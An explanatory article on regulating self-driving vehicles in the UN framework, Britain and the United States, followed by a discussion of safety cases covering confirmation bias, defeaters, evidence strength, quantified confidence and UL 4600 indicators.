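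UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but an official of the working party behind them told AFP they would do so in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January is more plausible for the type-approval regulation, because the 1958 agreement it was adopted under gives countries six months to object. The forum also adopted the same requirements under a 1998 agreement that covers the United States, Canada and China. That agreement doesn't provide for mutual recognition, so each country has to put the requirements into its own law.

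In Britain, the Secretary of State must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The safety principles will guide the authorisation decision once they are in force. The government has said it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and wipers. A driverless car that meets these standards needs no federal approval of its driving, though a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now attaches operating terms to such exemptions and can change those terms as the technology develops. A company might begin with a small, low-speed service and later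 ask permission to expand it.

NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. American law requires these requirements to be objective, with tests that let manufacturers check their own compliance. A safety case fits this system poorly because two competent reviewers can disagree about it. The United States voted for the UN rules in June, but it would have to reconcile their safety-case requirement with its own law. For now, NHTSA has proposed a chapter on safety cases among the topics for voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that comments are open until July 2027.

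Federal oversight therefore comes mainly after something goes wrong. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA says that following up on these reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Whether companies need permission beforehand depends on the state. KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026) names six states that require permits, including California, Texas and Arizona. New Mexico requires only that companies give five days' notice of testing and comply with traffic law. Campaigners told its legislators that companies don't have to submit any safety data.

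### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

A developer trying to show that its vehicle is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. The inquiry into the loss of the RAF Nimrod, for example, found that many of the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

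Defeaters are one reply, because they make looking for faults part of the work. They help less if the people who write them want the project to succeed, because a team can list 50 weak objections, answer them all and miss the one that matters. An independent reviewer who is free to add defeaters has less reason to stick to weak ones.

Engineers can also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good shuttle detects a child too late once in 1,000 trials and a bad one does so once in 20. If a shuttle passes ten trials in a row, that result is only about 1.7 times as likely for a good shuttle as for a bad one. If it passes 100 in a row, the result is about 150 times as likely. Both results are consistent with a good shuttle, but only the second is strong evidence against a bad one.

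### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and it is hard to combine confidence in each into confidence in the whole. Suppose the top claim depends on 20 others, each with a 95% probability of being true. The probability that all 20 are true is 36% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 95% if the same doubt affects them all, or as low as zero if no two can be false together. Engineers rarely know which of these cases is closest, so a single precise figure for the top claim can be misleading.

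*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that proposed ways of calculating this confidence can give implausible results. It found little evidence that safety engineers could rely on them when deciding whether to put a critical system into use.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that the decision doesn't need a single figure. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to check the reasoning first, then decide whether each remaining doubt is acceptable. That avoids false precision, but it leaves more to the assessors' judgement, and their confidence can still be misplaced.

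The indicators in UL 4600 provide a check on that judgement. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the shuttle detects at most one pedestrian in 1,000 too late. Over 10,000 encounters, the developer should then expect no more than about ten late detections. If the claim were true and late detections were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be less than 1%. Seeing 20 would therefore give the developer good reason to take the shuttles off the road, even if none had hit anyone.
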